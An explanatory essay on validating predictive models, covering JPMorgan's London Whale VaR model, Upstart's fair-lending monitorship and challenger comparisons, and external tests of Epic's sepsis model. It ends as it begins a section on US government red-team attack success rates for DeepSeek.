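Refusing to approve the model would have left the bank over its VaR limit at the end of January, and someone would have had to reduce the positions or keep signing exceptions. I expect that would have slowed the traders somewhat, but managers might simply have raised the VaR limit, given how lightly they treated another one. From mid-January the CIO was also breaching a limit on its sensitivity to credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. When this came up in February, the response in one email was "I have no memory of this limit", followed by a suggestion to recast it.

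In March, an independent estimate from another model also did the bank little good, because the people running the positions could dismiss it. A quantitative team outside the CIO had estimated that the portfolio could lose roughly $6 billion in an extreme case. CIO staff replied that their own worst case at the same confidence level was far below $2 billion, and wrote in one email that the new numbers "look like garbage". They objected that the other team had misstated the change in the size of the positions, and they may have been right about that. The eventual loss was still much closer to the outside team's figure.

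### Where the two investigations differ

The bank's investigators mostly described a failure of management. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from that July, called the CIO's judgement, execution and escalation poor and noted that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity. In their final account of the VaR model, the investigators focus on an inexperienced modeller, limited testing and a lack of follow-up. They mention the pressure on the validators but are cautious about its effect.

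The Senate staff paid more attention to how the new VaR figure helped the business. Their report covers the emails about the model under "Disregarding Limits" and those announcing the fall in VaR under misinformation to investors, regulators and the public. They also examined the bank's dealings with the OCC, its main supervisor. They saw the model change as one of the ways the bank responded to a breached limit without reducing the risk.

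The bank's task force had an obvious conflict of interest. Gandel (2013) pointed out in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review* that the task force declared its views on Dimon's role consistent with the conclusions Dimon had already reached. In the bank's defence, a board committee with its own lawyers and adviser reviewed the same events and agreed with the substance of the task force's findings, and the board halved Dimon's pay for the year. JPMorgan Chase also acknowledged in the *Form 8-K* (2013) announcing the reports that regulators and others might view the facts differently.

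The two accounts are compatible on most of what happened in the review and differ mainly on motive, which affects the remedy. If inexperience was to blame, the remedy is to hire more modellers and automate the spreadsheets, and JPMorgan did need to do both. If the traders' wish for a lower number drove the timetable, the validators also needed someone senior to complain to. The board committee partly addressed this by recommending more systematic reports on model risk and model approvals to the directors who oversee risk. The directors could have learned from such a report in February 2012 that a model with an unmet condition had just brought the bank back under its limit.

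## How Upstart's lending model was compared with alternatives

JPMorgan's validators never compared the new model with the old one. Lenders can use such challenger comparisons to judge whether a complex model is worth using, and to look for a model that rejects fewer applicants of one race without losing much money. From 2021 to 2024, the law firm Relman Colfax looked for such a model at Upstart, a US company that uses a machine-learning model to approve and price consumer loans.

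### Choosing the challenger

In lending, a simple challenger is often a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about an applicant and converts the total into a probability of default. When someone proposes a new model, the model the lender already uses is the natural challenger, because the lender has to decide whether to switch.

A validator can also rebuild the champion from the developer's written description. The copy should give nearly the same results, and if it doesn't, either the description or the code is wrong. Where a model would replace people, the challenger is the human process, and the loan officers should review the same files that the model scores. Chatbot testers similarly use known reference models to help interpret a new system's scores.

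The validator must test both models on the same cases, and neither developer can have used those cases beforehand. If the validator tested the champion on borrowers from 2023 and the challenger on borrowers from 2024, a rise in unemployment could look like a difference in model quality. A developer who spends six months tuning the champion and an afternoon on the challenger will usually find that the champion performs better. This uneven effort is harder to spot than a difference in test cases, so the report should state how much work went into each model.

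### Measuring the difference

Credit modellers often start with AUC, the area under the curve. AUC is the chance that the model rated a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

AUC depends only on how a model ranks borrowers. If a model doubled every predicted default rate, its AUC would not change, but a lender that set interest rates from the predictions would overcharge everyone. The validator therefore also checks calibration, which is whether about 3% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 3% actually default.

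Loss at a fixed approval rate is closer to the decision a lender makes. Each model approves, say, the 60% of applicants it ranks as safest, and the validator compares the losses. Both models must have the same approval rate because a model can reduce losses by approving fewer people.

Suppose a lender makes loans to all 10,000 applicants as an experiment, and two models each say which 6,000 they would have approved.

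| Applicants | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 5,400 | 216 | 4% |
| Only the champion approves | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Only the challenger approves | 600 | 54 | 9% |
| Neither approves | 3,400 | not needed | not needed |

The models disagree on 1,200 people, who are called the swap set because a lender that changed models would swap one group of 600 for the other. The two groups' default rates differ by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5 points (the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 600 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 600). The 95% interval is about 1.1 to 6.9 points, so the champion very probably selects borrowers who are less likely to default.

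A validator who ignored the overlap could easily miss the difference between the models. Over all 6,000 approvals, their default rates are 4.1% and 4.5%. If the validator treated these as two separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to 1.1 points, and the models would seem indistinguishable. But 5,400 of the borrowers are the same people, so chance variation in their defaults affects both models equally. A paired test removes this shared variation by looking only at the borrowers whom one model approved and the other did not.

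The champion model avoids 24 defaults per 10,000 applicants, which saves $120,000 if each default costs $5,000. A small lender might reasonably give that up for a formula its staff understand, but a lender with a million applicants would give up $12 million.

### The missing outcomes

Lenders seldom have the data in the third row of that table. If the champion was already in use, it rejected those 600 people, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Some will have borrowed elsewhere, but on different terms. The lender can guess whether the rejected applicants would have repaid by looking at similar borrowers who were approved, but this assumes the champion was right to treat the two groups as comparable on everything it measured.

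The best remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would reject, much as the motor insurer in the first section investigated random claims. If a lender approved 100 such applicants and 15 defaulted at a loss of $5,000 each, it would lose $75,000, less the interest the others paid. Few lenders will want to take that loss, but without such a sample, the champion is judged partly on data shaped by its own decisions.

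### The agreement with Upstart

Upstart launched its platform in 2014 to serve people with short credit histories. Its model used applicants' education as well as their credit files. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that otherwise similar applicants paid more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, but it stopped grouping colleges by their entrants' average test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted those incomes so that minority-serving colleges, as a group, were level with other colleges.

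Upstart already had to test its model for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, in return for an assurance that the CFPB would not take action over the model. According to the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments*, Upstart compared the model's results with those of a hypothetical model that used traditional credit data and no machine learning. In 2020 the CFPB also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models.

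In December 2020 Upstart signed a contract with the Student Borrower Protection Center and a civil-rights organisation, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which published it as *Auditing Agreement* (2020). The three parties appointed Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor, mainly to find out whether the model disadvantaged any legally protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative would predict as well. The firm brought in statisticians and machine-learning specialists. It did not examine Upstart's marketing or loan servicing.

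The monitor, Relman Colfax, released four public reports titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, followed the legal test for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. Under this test, the reviewer first checks whether the model causes a substantial disadvantage. If it does, the reviewer checks whether it serves a legitimate business need and, if so, whether the lender could meet that need with a less harmful model. Relman Colfax assumed that Upstart could show a business need and spent most of its effort on the alternatives.

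### Whom the model turned away

The monitor first studied applicants from the first quarter of 2021, leaving out those whom all of Upstart's partner banks would have refused under their own rules. This made it easier to attribute the results to Upstart's model. The monitor also assigned every applicant the same loan amount and term, so that differences in what people asked for could not affect the comparison.

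Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not record race, so Upstart estimated it from surnames and addresses. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group. The method is standard, but it adds some error to every figure that depends on it.

For approvals, Relman Colfax used the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 48% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.80. The monitor investigated any statistically significant ratio below 0.90. It set a stricter threshold than the 0.80 rule of thumb in US employment cases because it considered an automated lending model easier to alter and retest than a hiring process.

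The monitor compared prices using the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average interest rates divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. If the averages were 24% and 22% and the standard deviation was 8 percentage points, the result would be 0.25, below the monitor's threshold of 0.30.

Only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. The monitor found the same in data for the third quarter of 2021, and so did Upstart in its own figures for early 2022. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher prices, but all these gaps were below the threshold of 0.30. A joint announcement published by Upstart (2024) stated that the monitor had found no pricing disparities and omitted the threshold.

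The monitor did not adjust for credit scores or other measures of creditworthiness. If a credit score itself causes part of the gap, adjusting for it would hide that effect and remove the reason to look for a better measure. But a lender is entitled to prefer people who will repay, so the monitor treated a low ratio as a reason to search for alternatives, not as proof of illegal discrimination.

Upstart replied that the gap was "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may well be right, as Relman Colfax wrote that such gaps were not unusual in other credit models it had seen. But its findings cover only Upstart, so they do not show whether a Black applicant would have done better at an ordinary bank. The agreement also barred the monitor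 from publishing Upstart's specific test results, so outsiders know that the ratio was below 0.90 but not how far below.

The monitor separately looked for variables that worked mainly as stand-ins for race, sex or age, and found no good evidence of any. It could not rule out that the model combined harmless variables into a stand-in internally.

### The search for a fairer model

The monitor's team looked for alternatives by building a copy of Upstart's core model, which predicts default and early repayment. Early repayment matters because it costs investors interest. The team used a search program to try many combinations of Upstart's variables, leaving some out each time. It retuned the settings, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy and its effect on each group. It then checked promising candidates inside Upstart's own systems, including the software that sets prices and approves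 loans. The team considered race when choosing among models, but no candidate used it as an input.

The monitor would reject a candidate that failed normal validation, created a substantial new disadvantage for another group, or worsened an existing one, but would accept small side effects. In the monitor's hypothetical case, an alternative raises the approval ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers it for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The 0.90 threshold allows that model, though a ban on any worsening would block it.

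Two candidates received most of the attention in Relman Colfax's third report.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better, at least 0.90 |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
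| Investors' annual rate of return | 0.45 percentage points lower | 1.27 percentage points lower |

The "points" are units of Upstart's confidential error measure, so outsiders cannot judge their size directly. The last three rows are based on the assumption that Upstart's existing model predicted every borrower's risk correctly, which biases the profit figures against any alternative. The monitor knew this assumption was false, because it had found that the existing model predicted too many defaults.

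Model 2 was about as good as the existing model at identifying people who would default, so its extra error came mainly from elsewhere, presumably early repayment. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly labelled fewer reliable borrowers as likely to default. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 and rejected Model 4, but it had not yet checked one of its own conditions, which was whether Model 2 predicted risk much less accurately for some groups than for others.

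### How accurate is accurate enough?

Upstart and the monitor both used cross-validation to measure error. In this method, the developer divides past loans into equal parts, called folds, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the fold left out. Repeating this for every fold gives an error score for each, and an average across them.

When Upstart considers a new model, it runs the old and new models on the same folds and tests whether the average difference between the models is greater than chance would explain. It uses at least 15 paired differences, and it wanted to judge fairer alternatives the same way. The monitor instead measured how much the existing model's average was likely to vary. With five folds, the standard error was 10 points, so the monitor would accept an alternative up to 10 points worse.

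Invented scores show how the two methods can disagree.

| Fold | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 485 | 5 |
| 2 | 520 | 524 | 4 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 470 | 476 | 6 |
| 5 | 530 | 534 | 4 |
| Average | 500 | 504.8 | 4.8 |

The standard error of the existing model's average is about 11 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative. But the alternative is worse on every fold, and the standard error of the average difference is about 0.4, so Upstart would correctly conclude that the alternative predicts less well on these data. The standard error of the difference is so small because the harder folds are harder for both models, as with the 5,400 shared borrowers in the earlier example.

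Upstart therefore had the better statistical argument about whether a difference existed. It also had a commercial argument, since its business depends on money from lenders and investors who care a great deal about accuracy. It said a tolerance suitable for a bank might not suit a company that sells predictions.

The monitor asked whether the difference was large enough to matter. Upstart used its model even though it could not predict the model's future error to within 10 points, so it had apparently accepted results anywhere in that range. Some lenders tolerate a 5% fall in a common accuracy measure before they rebuild a model, and they apply the same tolerance to fairer alternatives. The monitor also argued that if an alternative must match the existing model exactly, a lender will rarely, if ever, adopt one. Developers choose the existing model because it scores best on their measure,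 so almost anything else will score a little worse.

The monitor's best evidence came from a test on later loans. It trained two models on loans made before December 2018, one with all of Upstart's variables and a fairer one with some removed. The fairer model was 8.9 points worse on held-back loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets.

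This was one experiment with a simplified version of Upstart's model. The monitor had used data up to early 2021 to decide which variables to remove, so the later loans were not entirely unseen. The test also included only loans that Upstart had approved. The experiment would need repeating over several periods before anyone relied on it to set a standard.

The monitor's tolerance is also awkward because it depends on the number of folds. With 15 folds, it would be nearer 5 points, and Model 2 would barely pass. With 60, it might be below 3 points, and Model 2 would fail even though neither model had changed. The monitor thought the 5-point figure was too narrow because repeated runs are not independent, and it did not set a fixed number for future use.

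The monitor argued that a lender cannot plausibly call a loss of accuracy unacceptable if it ignores equal losses elsewhere. But Upstart typically adopts a new model only if it reduces error by at least 1 point, which suggests that it regards a 4.8-point difference as meaningful. A better rule would set the largest acceptable financial loss before anyone saw the candidate models. If the parties had agreed to accept a loss of up to half a percentage point in investors' returns, Model 2's estimated loss of 0.45 points would have been within the limit, though the upper end of its margin of error might have exceeded it.

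No court or agency had set a numerical standard. Relman Colfax conceded in its final report that a court might side with Upstart and require equal accuracy, but saw a real chance that a court would not.

### What the extra complexity gained

In the later-loans test, the model with more variables was clearly better on loans from the years it was trained on, but barely better on later loans. A validator who compares a complex model with a simple one only on held-back loans from the training period may therefore overstate the gain.

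The results for Models 2 and 4 do not settle whether Upstart needed machine learning. Both were versions of its machine-learning model, so the results do not show how a logistic regression would have performed. In its second report, the monitor suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its model against those of a more interpretable one. The comparison with a traditional model that Upstart ran for the CFPB was closer to the ordinary use of a challenger, and a full validation report would have presented both comparisons side by side.

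### What the monitor could enforce

The monitor, Relman Colfax, could choose its tests and made the final decision on its recommendations after hearing the parties' comments. Upstart promised to adopt them within a commercially reasonable time. If it refused, the two advocacy groups could not ask a court to enforce that promise, but they could end the agreement, and with it their own promise not to sue Upstart for discrimination. In a validation report, Relman Colfax would be listed as the validator and Upstart as the approver.

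Upstart also replaced Model 2 before the monitor had finished analyzing it, and the monitor saw little point in recommending an alternative to a model no longer in use. The monitor instead asked Upstart to apply the same method to future models. Their final disagreement was therefore about a standard, which is easier to refuse than a specific model with known benefits.

Upstart adopted nearly everything else the monitor recommended. It improved the tests it runs before each model update, accepted the 0.90 threshold, and applied the monitor's other conditions for choosing an alternative. It also developed a new search method in which a second model detects disparities and helps reduce them during training. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use this method mainly when the approval ratio fell below 0.80, but the monitor recommended using it below 0.90. The monitor did not check how well the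 method worked.

Upstart also offered to create a special purpose credit programme, a legal way to lend on better terms to a disadvantaged group. The programme would have used applicants' neighbourhoods to decide who got lower rates. The monitor and the advocacy groups decided they could not collaborate on or endorse it. The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on accuracy.

### US rules in 2026

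Relman Colfax based its work largely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the CFPB has since reinterpreted. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from its regulation and stated that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the change. The new rule had an effective date of 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports about 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed.

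The CFPB argues that the act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, contains no basis for judging lenders by effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. A former CFPB official quoted there called the rule an invitation to discriminate and thought courts might reject it. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A search for less discriminatory models produces little such evidence because it measures outcomes.

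The change matters most for personal loans, credit cards and other lending unrelated to housing, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Mortgage lenders still faced disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act as of May 2026. The CFPB also barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme, so a lender trying Upstart's counter-offer today would have less freedom in designing it.

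The rule may be overturned in court. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their lawyers include the Legal Defense Fund, which had signed the Upstart agreement. This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

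States can still apply their own laws, and New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September 2026 to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders to consider race, which federal law forbids. According to the association's complaint, as described in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), someone challenging a lending practice need not show a large or statistically meaningful gap, and a home lender must prove that it had no less discriminatory way to reach the same goal. If the association has read the rule correctly, a New Jersey mortgage lender would need to record which alternatives it tested and why it rejected each one.

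## How a hospital tested the Epic sepsis model

Upstart will never learn whether most of the applicants its model rejected would have repaid. But hospital staff usually find out within days whether a patient developed sepsis, whatever the model predicted, so a hospital can do outcomes analysis on nearly every patient. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this with a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a health-records company, and found it much less accurate than Epic had reported. Much of the gap came from disagreement about what counts as sepsis and what counts as a prediction.

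Sepsis is a severe response to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure that a patient is developing sepsis, so even an hour or two of reliable warning would be valuable.

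### What the model does

Epic supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted its sepsis model. The first version is a logistic regression, which predicts sepsis from a weighted sum of inputs that include diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic built it on pooled data from three health systems, which did not include Michigan.

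The software calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan's hospital chose 6.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for ranking patients with sepsis above those without it.

### What Michigan found

An external validation tests a model on people from a place that supplied none of the data used to build it. The Michigan team published theirs in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. They looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019 and found sepsis in 2,552 of them (6.6%). According to Kamran and colleagues, the team left out hospitalisations in which the model could have alerted staff, presumably because an alert might have changed the treatment. The alerts in the table are therefore those the software would have sent.

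The AUC was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. The counts at a threshold of 6 are more informative.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 6 (alert) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, which was 33% here (843 of 2,552). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis, which was 12% (843 of 6,971). Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would have had no warning of two-thirds of the cases. The absence of an alert did little to rule out sepsis, because patients without one still had a 5.4% risk, not far below the average of 6.6%.

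The practical benefit was even smaller, because most of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged received antibiotics promptly anyway. Only 183 did not, or one for every 38 patients the model flagged overall.

A clinician could not have worked out any of this from the AUC, because it summarises performance over every possible threshold and a ward uses only one. The AUC also does not depend on the base rate, which is how common sepsis is among the patients. Suppose three hospitals use a model that flags 33% of patients who develop sepsis and 17% of those who do not, as at Michigan. The AUC could be 0.63 at all three, even if their base rates differed.

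| Base rate | Correct alerts per 10,000 patients | False alerts per 10,000 patients | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66 | 1,666 | 4% |
| 6.6% | 218 | 1,588 | 12% |
| 20% | 660 | 1,360 | 33% |

A hospital's patients can also change quickly. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many.

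### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that the codes are an unreliable guide to who had sepsis because hospitals and departments bill differently. The Michigan team used definitions based on those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh criticized Epic for using a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients, but did not accuse it of getting its analysis wrong.

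The definition of sepsis can greatly change the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a later version of the model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern US. The AUC was 0.85 under a definition for public-health surveillance, 0.89 under one common in research, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 across definitions. A report that gives an AUC without the definition is therefore hard to use.

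Epic had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, this trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

Testers must also decide which scores to count, because one hospital stay can produce hundreds. They often keep only the highest score before sepsis begins. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the later version in 31,951 hospitalisations. Counting every score separately, instead of only the highest per hospitalisation, lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to 4%. The lower figures are closer to what a nurse experiences when every high score triggers a new alert.

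The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* found that the first version also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Including low-risk patients can make a model look better than it will be on a ward. At Mass General Brigham, the emergency department sent patients home in 68% of visits. The AUC under the research definition was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that wants alerts on its wards should ask for the figure for admitted patients.

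### Predictions made after treatment began

The model's inputs include antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. Suppose a doctor orders them at 2:00, the score jumps at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 3:00. The model would appear to have given 45 minutes' warning, even though treatment was already under way. Statisticians call this leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

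Kamran and colleagues measured the problem in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
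|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model and the hospitalisations are the same in every row. The model looks very good with an AUC of 0.87, but an AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The last row matters most to a hospital that is buying the model to get patients treated sooner.

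Leakage probably does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47. The researchers also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so some of the decline must come from having less information earlier in the stay. Each patient is judged by their highest score, and excluding scores after treatment begins leaves fewer to choose from, which may lower the result for patients with sepsis. The simple model did almost as well as Epic's before patients met the sepsis definition, and slightly better before treatment.

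The first version of the model also did badly in two Houston emergency departments in 2023. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan team had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before launch, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, and that customers had "complete transparency" into how it worked.

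Epic was right that the threshold matters. Aquino, writing in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, gives company figures in which the positive predictive value rises from 16% at a low threshold to 50% at a high one. But Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and at a higher one the model would have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model than the choice of threshold, provided that staff would still have paid attention to alerts after dozens of false alarms.

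Epic also pointed to more favourable research. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study from 2023 that used diagnosis codes and found an AUC of 0.83. It also found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. But they warn that a hospital running a sepsis campaign may record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve.

### The revised model

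Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic also switched from defining sepsis by billing codes to using Sepsis-3, the research definition, which requires signs of both infection and organ failure.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

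| Health system | Base rate | AUC | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The researchers ran the old version in the background on the same patients, and the new version did better at every hospital. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. MetroHealth had the best AUC in the table but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Hospitals should not copy each other's thresholds. At Emory's threshold of 37, for example, Michigan would catch well under 60% of its sepsis cases.

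The 60% figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from that hour if a blood count is not yet available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

Staff at all four systems were already receiving the new model's alerts, which may have made it look more accurate. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to identify infection. The researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed after launch, which makes this less of a worry. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent test, in which the software stored its scores without showing them to clinicians. A silent test is the better design, and a hospital can run one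 before deciding whether to switch the alerts on.

In the silent test, the best-balanced threshold caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 21% of all visits. Of the flagged patients, 11% had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported from its own test. The results were probably close this time because Epic and the hospital used the same definition of sepsis and the hospital had trained the model on its own patients.

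Dutta and colleagues also repeated the leakage test. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before treatment, which seems generous given the drop. But a separate measure of precision rose in the same analysis, so the restriction may have changed the mix of patients as well as removing leakage.

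The case for replacing the old version is strong, but Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using it in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one. Neither 2026 study tested whether the new version's alerts save lives.

### Simple bedside scores

Doctors already had simpler ways to look for sepsis. SIRS is a checklist of temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cell count. Quick SOFA uses breathing, blood pressure and alertness, and the full SOFA score grades six organ systems. Wong and colleagues write that Epic's new model outperforms all three, but they cite earlier research for this and did not run the comparison on their own patients.

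PcMED Project's *How Does a New Sepsis Prediction Model Compare to Other Sepsis Determinations* summarises a 2023 study that probably used Epic's first version. The model had the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly does not flag). But SIRS and SOFA were much faster. The median time to a positive result was 7 minutes for SIRS, 28 for SOFA and 68 for the model at a threshold of 8. Only quick SOFA was slower, at 74 minutes. The model's delay is a serious weakness in a tool meant to give early warning. Hospitals already record most of what these scores need, so adding them to a silent test would take little extra work.

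### US disclosure rules in 2026

Since January 2025, companies that supply predictive tools with federally certified health-record software have had to show users 31 facts about each tool, including its intended use, training data, performance and how the developer validated it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Officials call this disclosure an AI model card, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains.

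The requirement was weaker on external validation than on most other points. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the external validation process and results on external data with the words "when available". A developer could therefore leave those entries empty if nobody had tested its model elsewhere, although an empty entry was still useful to a careful buyer.

In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that eliminates the model cards, as Pennic (2026) reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but settled on 14. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final version as significantly scaled back, though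 it still removes the model cards. ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that the rule will give developers more time for what hospitals need and bring more competitors into the market. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027.

Hospitals will then have to obtain these facts through their contracts, much as banks do with vendor models. Epic's customers may notice little difference, since Epic already describes to them how it developed the new version. A small hospital buying from a vendor that discloses less may get very little information, but it can still run a silent test. With 10,000 visits and 300 sepsis cases, it could measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about 6 percentage points.

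## How US government testers reported red-team results on DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, publishes attack success rates for Chinese models. An attack success rate is the share of red-team attempts that achieve their aim under a stated number of tries and kind of access. Red-teamers report this rate because people who misuse AI models search for weak points and reuse whatever works. Past failures are therefore a less reliable guide to future ones than they are for a hospital's sepsis model, since patients do not search for its weak points.

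CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and now appears as CAISSI on NIST's updates page. According to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), the new name reflects the government's term "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

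### The 2025 evaluation

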